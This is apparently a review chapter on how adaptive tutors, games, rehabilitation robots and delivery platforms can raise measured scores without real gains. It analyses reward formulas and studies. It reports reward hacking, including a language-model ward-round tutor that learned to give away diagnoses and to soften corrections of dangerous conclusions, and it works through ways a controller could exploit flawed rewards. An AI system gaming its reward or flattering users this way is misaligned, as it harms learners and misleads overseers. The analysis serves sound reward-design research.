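with the average and standard deviation taken over as much as the last 40 minutes. When the reading rises above 0.5, the asteroids slow down by 2 pixels per second. When it falls below −0.5, they speed up by the same amount.

Of the 70 students who volunteered, 52 provided complete data. Sahar and colleagues compared the adaptive game with one that ran constantly at the adaptive group's average speed and one that kept getting faster. When their learning curves began to level off, players in the adaptive group had higher scores (p = 0.002 against the other two groups). They also reached that point sooner (p = 0.039), although the overall comparison of the three groups on time fell just short of significance (p = 0.06). The scores came from the training game itself. Matching the average speed was a good precaution, but the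 adaptive game still slowed down when its players were struggling, which may have raised their scores without improving their skill.

The reading also misses constant strain. A player who grips the joystick hard throughout the game has a high average grip, so the formula treats that strain as normal and the asteroids don't slow down.

Sahar and colleagues used a fixed rule that also makes the game harder when stress is low, so it doesn't seek the lowest possible reading. A learned controller rewarded for low stress could get that reward in several ways. It could slow the asteroids so much that players stayed calm but learned very little. It could bore players until they barely held the joystick, or tire their hands until they could no longer squeeze it. Because the formula compares grip with its own recent average, the controller could also start with a frantic game and then ease off, so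 that ordinary strain would count as relaxation. These are inferences from the formula, and nobody has observed them.

Yuh and Jain (2026) use a better target in *A Personalized and Adaptive Intelligent Tutoring System for Psychomotor Learning*. Their tutor teaches people to land a simulated drone, and learners rate their mental workload from 0 to 100 after each attempt. The system compares this rating with 100 minus the learner's performance score and squares the gap. A learner who scores 40 should report a workload of about 60. If that learner reports 10, the squared gap is 2,500, so the system counts an idle beginner as a failure despite the low workload. The system has two other aims, realistic self-confidence and progress in skill, and it gives the workload aim more weight when the workload gap is large compared with the shortfalls on those two.

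Forty people trained with the tutor and then made five landings without it, so the controller could not directly affect the final measure. The eight learners for whom the system consistently gave priority to workload had the best final scores. This is weak evidence for the method, because the system gives priority to skill when scores are low, so strong learners were always less likely to end up in the group where skill consistently had priority. The groups did not differ significantly in how much they improved. Yuh and Jain also had no group with a non-adaptive tutor, so the study cannot establish whether the adaptation helped.

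### Deadlines for delivery riders

Few studies examine learned controllers that put users under time pressure, and no published case seems to show one gaming its measure with real users. The closest parallel is food delivery in China, where software sets deadlines for millions of riders.

In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* published a six-month investigation of the two largest platforms, Meituan and Ele.me, which Chuang (2020) translated into English. A former station manager for Meituan recalled that the longest time allowed for a three-kilometre delivery was an hour in 2016, 45 minutes in 2017 and 38 minutes in 2018. Late riders faced bad reviews, lower pay and even dismissal, so they sped, ran red lights and rode against traffic. One rider in Shanghai estimated that riding on the wrong side of the road saved five minutes per delivery.

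Caixin (2020) describes a vicious cycle in which riders race to meet a time limit and are then given a shorter one. *Understanding Human Intervention in the Platform Economy* (2023) gives a similar account of delivery platforms in general, where a courier's past speed determines the speed the platform expects next time. If a courier runs two red lights, such a system records a fast delivery and uses it as evidence that the trip can be done in that time. According to *Labor-right Protecting Dispatch of Meal Delivery Platforms* (2021), dispatch models served customers or profits and did not account for riders' risk on the road.

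Caixin's *Meituan Offers Glimpse Into How Takeout Delivery Times Are Set* (2021) summarises the explanation Meituan gave a year after the *Renwu* report. The company said it calculated four delivery times for each order and gave the rider the longest. One came from a machine-learning model, and the other three were "protection times" to stop the limit from becoming too short. This should slow the cycle, but one of the protection times depends on how long each step of a delivery typically takes. If riders typically speed, that estimate will be too short as well.

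The *Renwu* report is journalism and cannot isolate the algorithm's effect. Police in Shanghai recorded a rider killed or injured about every two days in the first half of 2017, but without the number of deliveries, that figure cannot show whether shorter limits made riding more dangerous. Human managers also intervened, and an Ele.me supervisor admitted that they did so to make conditions harder. Customers did get their food sooner, as average delivery times across the industry fell by ten minutes between 2016 and 2019. The riders' case is closer to that of Holmstrom and Milgrom's builder, whose bonus for finishing on time leads to careless work, except that here the riders and other road users bore the risk.

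In 2021 more than a dozen riders told AFP that little had improved (Seow and Zhang, 2021). An app in parts of Suzhou now records how long a rider waits at red lights and adds that time to the deadline, according to Xinhua's *From algorithms to social protection* (2026). By November 2026 Meituan and its competitor Taobao Flash Sale had also stopped docking pay for late deliveries, as 赵 reported in *骑手超时罚款退场！18家平台完成算法协商* (2026). Meituan's riders lose points instead, and those with too few must take training or stop accepting orders for a while.

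With the red-light allowance, stopping at a light no longer makes a rider late. But stopping still takes time that the rider could spend on another order. One Ele.me rider told *Renwu* that obeying every traffic law would halve the number of deliveries in a day.

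## Easier tasks and more help: higher scores without more skill

A controller can also raise a score by setting easier tasks or giving more help. The user then gets more answers right or moves more smoothly. Few people complain, because this is more pleasant than a tight deadline.

A higher score does not by itself show that the user has gained anything lasting. Soderstrom and Bjork (2015), in *Learning Versus Performance*, reserve the word "learning" for relatively permanent changes in knowledge or behavior, which still show after a break or in a new setting. They use "performance" for what a teacher can observe during practice or just after it.

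Experiments have shown that skill and performance can change separately. In 1930 Tolman and Honzik put rats in a maze every day for 17 days. One group found no food at the end until day 11, and until then it made as many errors as rats that never got food there. Once food appeared, its errors dropped almost at once to the level of rats that had found food from the start. The rats had been learning the maze all along, although their behavior hadn't shown it. In a 1969 study of ladder climbing, people who rested more between attempts climbed more rungs during training than people who rested little, but the group that rested little had caught up by a later test.

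The schedule of practice also matters. A swimmer can practise one stroke for 20 minutes before moving to the next, or switch strokes every ten minutes and come back to each. According to Soderstrom and Bjork, repeating one thing usually gives better performance within the session, while spreading practice out usually gives better long-term retention. They write that the conditions that produce the most errors during practice often produce the most learning. Learners tend not to notice this. They judge their learning by their performance in practice, and some come to prefer the worse method.

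This makes rewards hard to design, because the data available during a session measure performance rather than learning, and users also tend to prefer sessions in which they perform well. Rewarding errors would be no better, since a child who fails at everything may learn very little.

### Tutors trained on a convenient number

In 2000, Beck, Woolf and Beal described ADVISOR, an early learned tutor. They wanted a designer to be able to choose a teaching goal and let the system find a policy for it. They applied it to a program that taught arithmetic to schoolchildren, and rewarded it for minimising the time a pupil spent on each problem. The controller learned its policy on a simulated pupil they had built from records of earlier users.

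In a trial with real pupils, those taught by ADVISOR's learned policy took significantly less time per problem than those using the ordinary program. ADVISOR achieved what it was rewarded for, but the pupils may have been faster because they were better at arithmetic, or because they got easier problems or more generous hints. The trial compared speed, so its result can't show which explanation is right or whether ADVISOR gamed the measure.

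In *Pedagogical Safety in Educational Reinforcement Learning*, Olukola and Rahimi (2026) used simulated students to look for this kind of gaming in a tutor. The tutor teaches 27 Python programming concepts and picks one of eight actions at each step, such as giving a hint, an explanation or an exercise. One of the eight, encouragement, raises engagement in the simulation more than any other action can, by up to 0.8, but adds nothing to the student's mastery.

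They trained the tutor with different rewards and ran 120 sessions of 150 steps each, or 18,000 interactions. A quarter of these used a reward for engagement alone and a quarter used a reward for mastery alone. A third version mixed the two, with a weight of 0.3 on engagement, 0.5 on mastery and 0.2 on whether the action suited the student's situation. (The fourth had the mixed reward and limits on what the tutor could choose.)

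| | Engagement reward | Mixed reward | Mastery reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouragement | 25.8% | 32.6% | 1.9% |
| Explanations | 19.9% | 18.7% | 67.5% |
| Hints and examples | 47.4% | 36.2% | 18.5% |
| Exercises and challenges | 4.4% | 7.6% | 9.4% |
| Checks of knowledge | 2.6% | 5.0% | 2.7% |
| Gain in mastery, average student | 0.013 | 0.012 | 0.018 |

A tutor that chose evenly among the eight actions would give encouragement 12.5% of the time. A tutor rewarded for engagement gave it twice as often. More surprisingly, a tutor with half its reward weight on mastery gave encouragement even more often than that.

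Olukola and Rahimi suggest that encouragement offers a dependable reward whenever the gain from teaching is small or uncertain. This is more likely than one would expect from the weights alone, because they multiply changes in engagement by 3 and changes in mastery by 100 before applying the weights. Encouragement at full strength therefore receives 0.3 × 3 × 0.8 = 0.72. An action that raises mastery by 0.01, about the usual size of a step, receives 0.5 × 100 × 0.01 = 0.5 from the mastery gain alone. A typical teaching action thus needs some extra reward for engagement to match full-strength encouragement, which a designer might not expect when mastery has a weight of 50%.

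Encouragement teaches nothing in the simulation because Olukola and Rahimi programmed it that way. They call this a worst case, since encouragement may keep a struggling student working. The optimiser exploited a loophole they had left in the reward, and a real tutor may not have the same one. The harm was also modest. The gains in the table are all tiny on the mastery scale, which runs from 0 to 1, and the mixed-reward tutor's students did not end up significantly behind those of the version with limits.

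In the mastery column, where the reward left out engagement, the tutor spent two-thirds of its time explaining and less than a tenth on exercises and challenges. This produced the largest gain of the three in the simulation. In a real class, the tutor could not measure mastery directly and would have to estimate it from students' answers, which would bring back the gap between performance and learning.

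*PedagoReLearn* (Hallmark, 2026) deliberately leaves that gap out of its simulation, in which the student never forgets. A tutor chooses among teaching, quizzing and reviewing until every concept reaches the top level. It loses 1 point per step, regains 1 for a correct quiz answer, loses 0.2 for a wrong one, and gains 500 for finishing. The trained tutor finished in about 25 or 26 steps, compared with 37 for a fixed rotation of the three actions.

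Hallmark calls the learned policy "quiz-dominant" and says this conflicts with what psychologists know about durable learning. But the policy favored quizzes only slightly. They made up 36.1% of actions in one version and 38.6% in another, against 33.3% in the fixed rotation. Quizzing also helps people retain material, because they have to retrieve it from memory. The penalty for each step seems a bigger problem. Soderstrom and Bjork describe a 1929 experiment by Krueger in which some people stopped studying a list of words once they could recall all of it, and others continued for as many trials again. The second group remembered more on tests up to 28 days later. Hallmark's reward subtracts points for each of those extra trials, and the tutor gains nothing from them because its student never forgets.

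Help can also go as far as giving the answer away. *ClinTutor-R1* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to lead groups of medical students through a case by asking questions, as a senior doctor does on a ward round. In early training runs, the reward emphasized whether the group reached the right diagnosis, and the tutor learned to reveal it too soon. The group's success rate went up, but the students lost the chance to weigh the evidence and reason through the case themselves.

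A reward for friendliness had a worse effect, making the tutor so agreeable that it sometimes softened or skipped its correction when a student drew a dangerous medical conclusion.

These students were also language models, and He and colleagues don't report how often either happened. This is still a better example of gaming than the encouragement tutor, because telling people the answer really does help them give it, so nobody had to write down a number that made the empty action attractive. He and colleagues then changed the reward to score the questioning as well as the outcome, and 200 real medical students gave the finished tutor the highest average rating of the systems they tried. The ratings covered the quality of the teaching and the experience of using the systems, and students are not well placed to judge from these how much they learned.

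### An easy exercise that nobody is given

A reward can depend on the difficulty of questions as well as the student's success, so that a tutor gains little from asking trivial ones. Girard, Minn and colleagues (2026) use such a reward in *Counterfactual Learning of New Adaptive Instructional Policies using Logged Data*. They used the records of almost 140,000 students on real learning platforms to look for a better policy for choosing the difficulty of exercises.

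They first put students and exercises on one scale with the Rasch model, a standard tool in testing:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A student of ability 0 is about average. Such a student has a 50% chance on an exercise of difficulty 0 and a better chance on anything below it. The reward is zero for a wrong answer. For a right one it is

a − a_min

where a is the exercise's difficulty and a_min is the difficulty of the easiest exercise in the bank. The expected reward is therefore (a − a_min) times the probability of success. The easiest exercise earns nothing even when the student gets it right, which rules out the trick of staying at level 1 for ever.

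To find the best difficulty, consider making an exercise slightly harder. Each success is then worth a little more, but successes become rarer. The two effects balance when

(a − a_min) × probability of failure = 1

Suppose the easiest exercise has difficulty −3. The best difficulty for an average student, with ability 0, is then about −0.44, where the student succeeds 61% of the time. If someone adds an exercise of difficulty −6 for complete beginners, the best difficulty for the same student falls to about −1.31, where the success rate is 79%. The lesson becomes much easier even though the student's ability has not changed and the student will never see the new exercise.

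This happens because the new exercise adds 3 points to the reward for every success, whatever the difficulty. Success therefore counts for more relative to difficulty, and the easier choice now has the higher expected reward. Before the change, the expected reward was 1.56 for the harder choice (−0.44) and 1.33 for the easier one (−1.31). Afterwards, it is 3.38 for the harder choice and 3.69 for the easier one. The best expected reward has also more than doubled, from 1.56 to 3.69, so a dashboard that tracked the average reward would show a large improvement in the week that the lessons became easier.

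The effect isn't confined to invented numbers. Girard and colleagues give the difficulty of the easiest exercise in each of their four datasets, and the same formula then gives the level it would favor for a student of ability 0:

| Dataset | Easiest exercise | Best difficulty | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASSISTments 2009 | −1.29 | 0.39 | 40% |
| ASSISTments 2015 | −1.76 | 0.13 | 47% |
| RoboMission | −3.70 | −0.70 | 67% |
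| Pix | −4.75 | −1.01 | 73% |

The scale is fitted separately to each dataset, so a difficulty of −1 on one platform need not match −1 on another. Success rates are easier to compare. The same formula would have the average student fail most of the time on one platform and succeed nearly three times in four on another, though nobody had decided that either rate was right for those students. For ASSISTments 2009, the researchers kept only the 8,000 exercises that students attempted most often. Keeping a rarely used easy exercise would have changed the target again.

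Girard and colleagues describe their reward as capturing well-calibrated success rather than gains in learning. Their best policies improved the estimated reward by up to 38.9%. The shifting minimum does not distort this comparison, because each comparison stays within one exercise bank. But the estimates come from old records, and no student had yet used the new policies.

Nobody has seen a tutor exploit the easiest exercise, and a controller that can only choose from the bank cannot add one. The flaw is in the formula, and it would cause drift when people add material during ordinary maintenance. Replacing a_min with a constant would stop the drift. The constant would still determine how often students succeed, so a teacher should choose it.

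### Robots that do the patient's work

In physical training, more help means more force from the machine. Therapists have good reason to want some, because it lets a patient who cannot complete a movement alone feel it done properly, and success is encouraging. But people adjust to help. *Robotic Technologies for Hand Recovery After Stroke* (Reinkensmeyer, 2026) uses "slacking" to mean an automatic, slow reduction in effort when the error in a movement is small.

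A toy model with invented numbers shows where this can lead. A patient and a robot share the load of holding up the patient's arm, and the error is the part of the load that neither carries. After each movement, the robot adds half of the error to its force. The patient also adds half of the error, but loses 10% of the previous effort. The robot's force stops changing only when the error is zero, and with no error, the patient's effort keeps fading. The two forces can therefore settle only when the robot carries the whole load and the tracking is perfect.

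If the robot's force also fades by 10% after each movement, the patient's force and the robot's force each settle where the 10% lost equals the gain of half the error, which happens when each force is five times the error. The patient and the robot then each carry about 45% of the load, and about 9% is unsupported, so the hand sags a little below the target. This robot is much better for the patient but has the worse tracking score, so training a controller to minimize tracking error would favor the first robot.

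Something similar happened with real stroke patients. *Review of control strategies for robotic movement training after neurologic injury* (2009) describes an adaptive controller that learned from tracking errors how much force each patient needed. The patients let it take over most of the work of lifting the arm. Its designers then added a "forgetting" term that reduced the robot's force whenever the error was small. Patients put in more effort, and tracking error rose only slightly.

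Forgetting does not fully remove the problem. Secoli, Milot and colleagues (2011), in *Effect of visual distraction and auditory feedback on patient effort*, tested a robot of this kind with people who had a weak left arm after a stroke. They followed a dot moving from side to side on a screen while the robot helped hold the arm up. In some runs they also had to watch for symbols in the corners of the screen and click a mouse with the other hand.

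In the ordinary runs, 13 patients carried about half of their arm's weight and the robot carried the rest. When they also had to watch for symbols, they carried only about a quarter, and the robot took up much of the difference. Their vertical tracking error doubled, so the robot's help did not completely hide the change. But neither the error nor the robot's force rose significantly in the side-to-side direction, which was the direction the dot moved. A game that scored only how well the hand kept pace with the dot might have shown nothing wrong while the patients' lifting effort halved.

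When the robot also beeped faster as the error grew, the patients returned to nearly their usual effort, even with the symbols on the screen.

It is harder to show that slacking slows recovery. *A structural causal model for robot-assisted upper-limb neurorehabilitation* cites an analysis by Casadio and Sanguineti, who fitted a model to data from a clinical study and found that patients who slacked more improved less. That is a correlation, and patients with worse injuries might both slack more and recover less. Reinkensmeyer knows of only two clinical trials in which robot therapy did significantly worse than the comparison treatment. One used an early version of the Lokomat, a walking robot, which did nothing to prevent slacking. The other used a robot that moved patients' wrists while the patients stayed passive. Both results are consistent with slacking slowing recovery, but two trials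 are few in a large field.

Not everyone slacks when a robot helps. *Performance-based robotic assistance during rhythmic arm exercises* followed two patients through five assisted trials. The robot's help with smoothness did not increase from trial to trial, as it would have if the patients had been leaving more of the work to it. The robot could also help with the size and speed of the movement, but this help never switched on because both patients moved well enough without it.

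Engineers wrote the rules by which these robots adapted, so none of the robots learned to encourage slacking. The first version of the rule in the 2009 review was poorly suited to its purpose. A learned controller rewarded for accurate movement could come to encourage slacking through search, but this is an inference from how the engineers' rule behaved.

### Success that the controller holds steady

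One way to stop a robot from helping too much is to fix how often the patient should succeed. Taheri, Rowe and colleagues (2014), in *Design and preliminary evaluation of the FINGER rehabilitation robot*, did this for a game modelled on *Guitar Hero*, in which players bend the index finger, the middle finger or both in time with a song. After every note the player hits, the robot reduces its help by one small step. After every miss, it increases its help by α steps. The help stops drifting when the reductions and increases cancel out:

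success rate = α / (α + 1)

The player's success rate settles at 50% when α = 1, 75% when α = 3, and 99% when α = 99. The formula includes nothing about the player. In tests with 16 people who had had a stroke, average success rates were 47.7%, 73.8% and 97.6%, close to these targets, although some players had far more use of their hands than others.

The success rate therefore indicates almost nothing about ability, as in the maze game that held its players near 75%. The exception was four people without a stroke, who averaged 72.2% when the target was 50% because the robot could remove all of its help but could not make the game harder than that. Success becomes informative again once the controller cannot adjust the difficulty any further.

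Progress shows instead in how little help the patient needs. But the amount of help reflects effort as well as ability, so a strong patient who makes little effort may need as much help as a weak one who is trying hard.

Taheri and colleagues separated the two by measuring effort on about 15% of the notes, chosen at random. On these notes, the robot set its controls to a fixed value, blocked the finger and measured how hard the finger pushed. They compared this force with the most the patient could manage. The rule that adjusted the help did not use these notes. A trial like this, run under fixed conditions that the controller cannot change and used only for measurement, is called a probe trial. The probes showed that effort fell as the success rate rose (p = 0.0024) and was lowest in the condition where patients hit the most notes.

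Choi, Gordon and colleagues (2011), in *Feasibility of the adaptive and automatic presentation of tasks (ADAPT) system*, measured performance at a fixed difficulty outside the training session. Five stroke patients practised tasks such as turning a doorknob and opening a jar for about an hour and a half, using a robot that simulated the feel of each object. A rule raised or lowered the difficulty to keep performance near a target level. The patients also did the tasks before training and an hour after it, always at the easiest setting and without feedback. They completed the tasks they had practised significantly faster the second time.

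The controller could not have produced that gain by making the task easier, because the setting was the same both times. But the study had no comparison group, and patients may have become quicker just by getting used to the robot. An hour also leaves little time for forgetting, so by Soderstrom and Bjork's definition, the later test comes closer to measuring performance than learning.

### Harm without any search

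A tutor can raise practice scores and damage learning even if nobody has trained it to do so. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports the best-known evidence, a trial with nearly a thousand pupils at a high school in Turkey. Some pupils practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4. Others used a version that was given hints written by teachers and instructed not to give away the answer. A third group had only their usual books and notes.

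During practice, pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than the third group, which had books and no chatbot, and those with the guarded version scored 127% higher. All of them then sat an exam without AI. Pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than the book group. Those who had used the guarded version did about as well as the book group, so practising with it had no detectable effect on their exam scores.

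Practice scores would have been a poor way to rank the three conditions. Pupils who used books scored lowest in practice, yet on the exam they did as well as those who had used the guarded tutor and better than those who had used the ordinary chatbot. But nobody had trained either chatbot to raise these pupils' practice scores. The ordinary one gave answers because pupils asked for them and it had no instructions not to. The harm came from poor design, not from a learned controller gaming the score.

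To establish learned gaming, a study would have to show that training on the reward moved the policy towards raising scores without raising skill, and that users learned less, or no more, as a result. The ADVISOR study trained a policy and involved real pupils, but did not test what they learned. The ward-round tutor shifted towards giving answers as it trained, but its students were simulated. Bastani and colleagues tested real pupils on an exam, but their tutors did not learn from practice scores.

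How to fix the problem depends on its cause. In the Turkish school, better hints and a few instructions were enough to remove the loss on the exam. But if a company then kept training the guarded tutor to raise practice scores, giving away an answer would earn a higher reward than giving a hint that left the pupil stuck, and the training would gradually undo the effect of the instructions.

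## Rewarding improvement: how the starting point can move

A designer who worries that the controller will choose easy tasks might reward improvement instead of performance. A child who already gets nine in ten right at level 1 has little room to improve there, so the controller gains little by keeping the child at that level. But a system has to measure improvement from a baseline, and the controller may be able to lower the baseline instead of raising the final score.

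### When the ups and downs cancel

The simplest reward for improvement is the change in score since the previous measurement. With scores s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃, the total is

(s₁ − s₀) + (s₂ − s₁) + (s₃ − s₂) = s₃ − s₀

Each intermediate score is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels out. This holds for any number of steps, and mathematicians call it a telescoping sum.

Suppose a controller can lower a user's score from 10 to 6 by tightening a time limit, and bring it back to 10 by relaxing the limit. If it does this twice, the scores are 10, 6, 10, 6, 10. The rewards are −4, +4, −4 and +4, which add up to zero because each gain cancels the loss before it.

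Reinforcement learning often gives later rewards less weight, and then the cancellation is no longer exact. If each reward counts for 0.9 of the one before, a score that goes from 10 up to 14 and back earns 4 − 0.9 × 4 = 0.4. The lecture notes *Inverse RL* give a form that fixes this:

reward = γ × new score − old score

With γ at 0.9, going from 10 to 14 and back now earns −1.9, and so does staying at 10 for both steps.

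Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that adding a reward of this form to an existing one does not change which policy is best. They also showed that other additions may make a worse policy score highest, unless the designer knows more about the situation.

Because the total reward is the last score minus the first, an adaptive controller can still increase it by making the last measurement easy.

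### Three ways to lose the protection

The cancellation works only if the reward adds every gain and subtracts every loss, starting from a score the controller did not influence. The table compares the user above with one who improves one point at a time.

| How the reward counts improvement | 10, 6, 10, 6, 10 | 10, 11, 12, 13, 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Every change, with its sign | 0 | 4 |
| Gains only | 8 | 4 |
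| Size of each change, up or down | 16 | 4 |
| New baseline each session | 8 | 2 |

In the last row, the second and fourth scores open two sessions, and the third and fifth close them. A controller that begins each session with a tight time limit gets a baseline of 6, then relaxes the limit and finishes at 10. The fall happens before the system records the baseline, so it never enters the reward. (Xu and Zhang's reward for faster arithmetic avoids this because its initial response time is a constant.)

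Under each of the three faulty counts, the controller earns more from the user who learned nothing than from the one who went from 10 to 14. This follows from the formulas, but no published study seems to have documented a controller exploiting this with real users. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm described a case without a human user, in which a program learning to ride a bicycle towards a goal received extra reward for getting closer. It lost no reward for riding away, so it learned to ride in a loop and collect the extra reward repeatedly.

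### Learning progress as a reward

Researchers call this kind of improvement learning progress, and several have built teaching systems around it. In *Reinforcement Teaching*, Lewandowski, Muslimani and colleagues (2022) trained a controller to teach other machine-learning programs. In their tests on simulated navigation and robot tasks, the teacher lost 1 point per step until the student reached a target level, and also received the change in the student's performance, whether positive or negative. They always measured performance on the final task, even when the teacher had set a different one for practice, so the changes add up to the student's final performance minus its starting performance. Students scored higher with this added signal on a measure of how quickly and how well they learned, averaging 26.5 in one task and 34.6 in another, compared with 20.3 and 16.5 when the teacher had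 only the penalty.

Lewandowski and colleagues also describe an alternative for scores without a fixed scale, which gives +1 for any rise and −1 otherwise. These rewards do not telescope, so they can add up to a gain even when the score ends where it began. If a score drops from 10 to 6 in one step and then climbs back a point at a time, the teacher receives −1 once and +1 four times, for a total of 3. The penalty of 1 per step reduces that total to −2. But a student stuck at 10 for the same five steps would give the teacher a total of −10, so under this formula the teacher would still do better to make a stuck student's score fall and let it recover.

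In *Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning*, Matiisen, Oliver and colleagues (2017) trained neural networks to add long numbers and navigate mazes in *Minecraft*. Their teacher's reward is also signed, and they point out that it telescopes. However, the teacher chooses the next task by the absolute value of recent progress, so a task on which the student is getting worse ranks as high as one on which it is improving equally fast. They designed it this way because a falling score means that the network is forgetting and needs more practice. Using the absolute value improved almost every version of their method.

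Swings in the score mislead some versions more than others. One averages the signed changes before taking the absolute value, so swings of −4 and +4 mostly cancel. Another draws one recent change at random for each task and picks the task with the largest change in either direction. It would always choose a task on which the score keeps swinging between 10 and 6 over one on which the student steadily gains one point at a time. This teacher follows a fixed rule and cannot learn to cause the swings. With a human student, though, a falling score might be due to tiredness, and more of the same task would be a poor remedy.

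A tutor for children aged seven and eight uses a moving window. Clement, Lopes and colleagues (2013), in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, taught them to pay for things and give change. For each kind of exercise, the reward is

success rate in the recent half of the window − success rate in the earlier half

If the window covers eight attempts, and a child gets one of the first four right and three of the last four, the reward is 0.5. An exercise the child has mastered earns zero, and so does an impossible one.

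Over a long course, these overlapping comparisons largely cancel too. But the tutor chooses exercises using a running value for each one, not the total. Older results fade from this value, and exercises with high values are offered more often. If a child loses concentration for four attempts and then recovers, the exercise can look productive because the drop has partly faded by the time the recovery counts. Clement and colleagues acknowledge that distraction produces false signals. Their second version estimates each skill directly and makes the reward proportional to the change in the estimate. The total then telescopes to the final estimate minus a starting value that the controller cannot change.

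They tried both versions in a study of 400 children from 11 schools. Children with the adaptive tutors reached harder levels on most kinds of exercise than those who followed an expert's fixed sequence. This is weak evidence of learning, since the tutor decides which exercises a child sees. The tests children took a few days before and after using the software are a better check, but they left out giving change for two objects, the kind of exercise on which the adaptive groups had their clearest lead.

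Rewarding improvement divided by the amount of practice creates a different problem, because it would favor stopping early. *PACE* (2026), a system for training 9-1-1 call-takers, uses each trainee's average gain in estimated mastery per practice session to estimate how fast they learn, which is reasonable. If that average were the reward, the system would receive 0.17 for a trainee who gains 0.3 in the first session and 0.1 in each of the next two, but 0.3 for one who gains 0.3 in the first session and then quits.

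### Who takes the second test

Designers can avoid most of these problems by testing people once before the controller acts and once at the end. Bassen, Balaji and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for the Adaptive Scheduling of Educational Activities*, did this in a short online course on linear algebra for Amazon employees. Everyone took a six-question test at the start, and those who finished took the same test again. In between, the controller chose from 12 activities, such as videos and worked examples, and decided when to end the course. For a learner who finishes, its total reward is

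1 + points gained − 0.2 × number of activities

The points gained include only questions that the learner got wrong on the first test and right on the second. A learner who answers only the first three questions correctly on the first test, and only the other three on the second, therefore earns the controller 3 points without any rise in score. Bassen and colleagues left out losses because some come from a lucky guess on the first test or a slip on the second. Counting only gains does little harm here because each learner takes only two tests and the controller cannot lower the first score. They reported results as the ordinary difference between the two scores.

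The timing of the rewards leaves a larger loophole. The controller receives 1 point as soon as it assigns an activity, but loses 1.2 points per activity only when the learner takes the final test. The early points encouraged it to try longer courses while it was still learning. However, a learner who leaves after eight activities earns the controller 8 points, while one who finishes earns it at most 6.8, by gaining all six points after a single activity. Bassen and colleagues do not say whether the training included people who left. If it did, the controller does not seem to have exploited the loophole, since the average number of activities fell from about ten to about four as training went on and the completion rate held steady.

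Dropout can also distort the comparison between courses. Suppose five learners would each gain 3 points and five would each gain 1, an average of 2. If four of those who would gain 1 leave before the second test, the average among those who remain rises to 2.67, although nobody has learned any more. If the four who left are counted as gaining nothing, the average across all ten falls to 1.6.

Of the 1,987 people who enrolled in the trial, 1,830 had the learned controller, 91 followed a fixed order and 66 chose their own activities. Those with the controller gained more than the fixed-order group and did fewer activities. Their gains did not differ significantly from those of the people who chose for themselves, but significantly more of the people who chose for themselves dropped out. Bassen and colleagues suggest that the loss of less motivated learners may partly explain that group's good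 result. They also propose adding a penalty for dropout to the reward. Without one, a controller rewarded for the average gain among finishers could increase its reward by driving weak learners away, although nobody has reported this.

### When users hold back

Users can influence the baseline as well. If good performance brings harder targets, a person may be better off doing less than they can. Economists call this the ratchet effect.

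Cardella and Depew (2016), in *Testing for the Ratchet Effect*, paid people to fill envelopes for two periods of ten minutes. The rate was 20 cents an envelope in the first period. In one version of the experiment, anyone who filled more than 29 envelopes in that period received only 10 cents each in the second. Consider a fast worker who can fill 54 envelopes in the first period and 63 in the second:

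- Full effort throughout: 54 × $0.20 + 63 × $0.10 = $17.10
- Stopping at 29 in the first period: 29 × $0.20 + 63 × $0.20 = $18.40

The worker earns $1.30 more by filling 25 fewer envelopes. Cardella and Depew found strong evidence that people held back under this rule. They were also less productive in the second period, probably because they had practised less, which would defeat the purpose of a training system.

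People held back very little when the lower rate depended on how many people in a group of seven exceeded 29. Someone who slowed down bore the whole cost but had only a small influence on the group's rate. When the groups could talk for three minutes beforehand, people held back again.

The effect also appears in ordinary workplaces. Bellemare and Shearer (2014), in *Measuring Ratchet Effects within a Firm*, studied tree planters who normally earned 16 cents a tree and did not know they were in an experiment. On some land, the manager promised to raise the rate if average output in the first two or three days was lower than on a similar block. Adjusted for weather, output fell by 19% overall. It fell by 15% on a small block and by 39.6% (30% in the paper's introduction) on a larger one, where a higher rate would last longer. Only eight planters worked on the larger block, so the exact size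 of the effect is uncertain.

People do not always hold back. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) found substantial ratchet effects in an experiment without labor market competition, but competition almost eliminated them. Cardella and Depew describe a 1998 experiment by Chaudhuri in which most workers revealed their ability from the start. Employers in that experiment seldom raised their demands, so workers had little to fear from revealing it.

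An adaptive game that sets difficulty from one player's results gives that player the same kind of incentive as the individual envelope rule, and the players who lost on purpose before hard levels were responding to it. A delivery rider's situation is closer to the group version, because a rider who slows down loses money at once and barely changes a time limit that depends on many riders. Pupils and patients may have less reason to hold back than paid workers, since many of them want harder tasks as they improve.

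Learners can also have an incentive to raise their starting score rather than lower it. In the Amazon course, each extra point on the first test was associated with 0.6 fewer activities among the last 200 learners, so someone who wanted to finish quickly had a reason to do well on that test.

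## Noise, substitute signals and simulated users

A score can also rise when nobody has moved the baseline, because a search for the highest reading favours lucky ones.

Suppose a tutor has ten equally good hints for the same question, and half of the pupils who read any one of them then answer correctly. The tutor shows each hint to 100 pupils. The ten success rates will differ by chance, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The highest of ten draws from a bell curve lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the best-looking hint will seem about 7.7 points better than it is. The tutor will report a success rate of nearly 58% for that hint, and the rate will fall back to about 50% when the next 100 pupils read it.

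The exaggeration grows with the number of settings compared. With the same error, the best-scoring of two equally good settings looks 2.8 points too good on average, and the best-scoring of 100 looks 12.5 points too good. More data per setting reduces the exaggeration, to about 0.8 points if 10,000 pupils see each of the ten hints. *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students* (Schmucker, Pachapurkar and colleagues, 2025) assessed 43,000 ways of helping students who had answered a question wrongly. Even with a million students, a rarely asked question may have only a few answers for each hint.

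Statisticians correct for this by pulling every reading towards the average, which they call shrinkage:

corrected value = average + B × (reading − average)

B = variance of true values / (variance of true values + variance of errors)

The ten hints have the same true value, so B is 0 and the corrected value for each is the average. If the true values also had a standard deviation of 5 points, B would be 0.5. The highest of the ten readings would then be about 10.9 points above average, and the corrected value would be about 5.4 points above average, so about half of the winner's apparent advantage would be real. A designer can estimate the error variance by measuring some settings twice, and then subtract it from the variance of the readings to estimate the variance of the true values.

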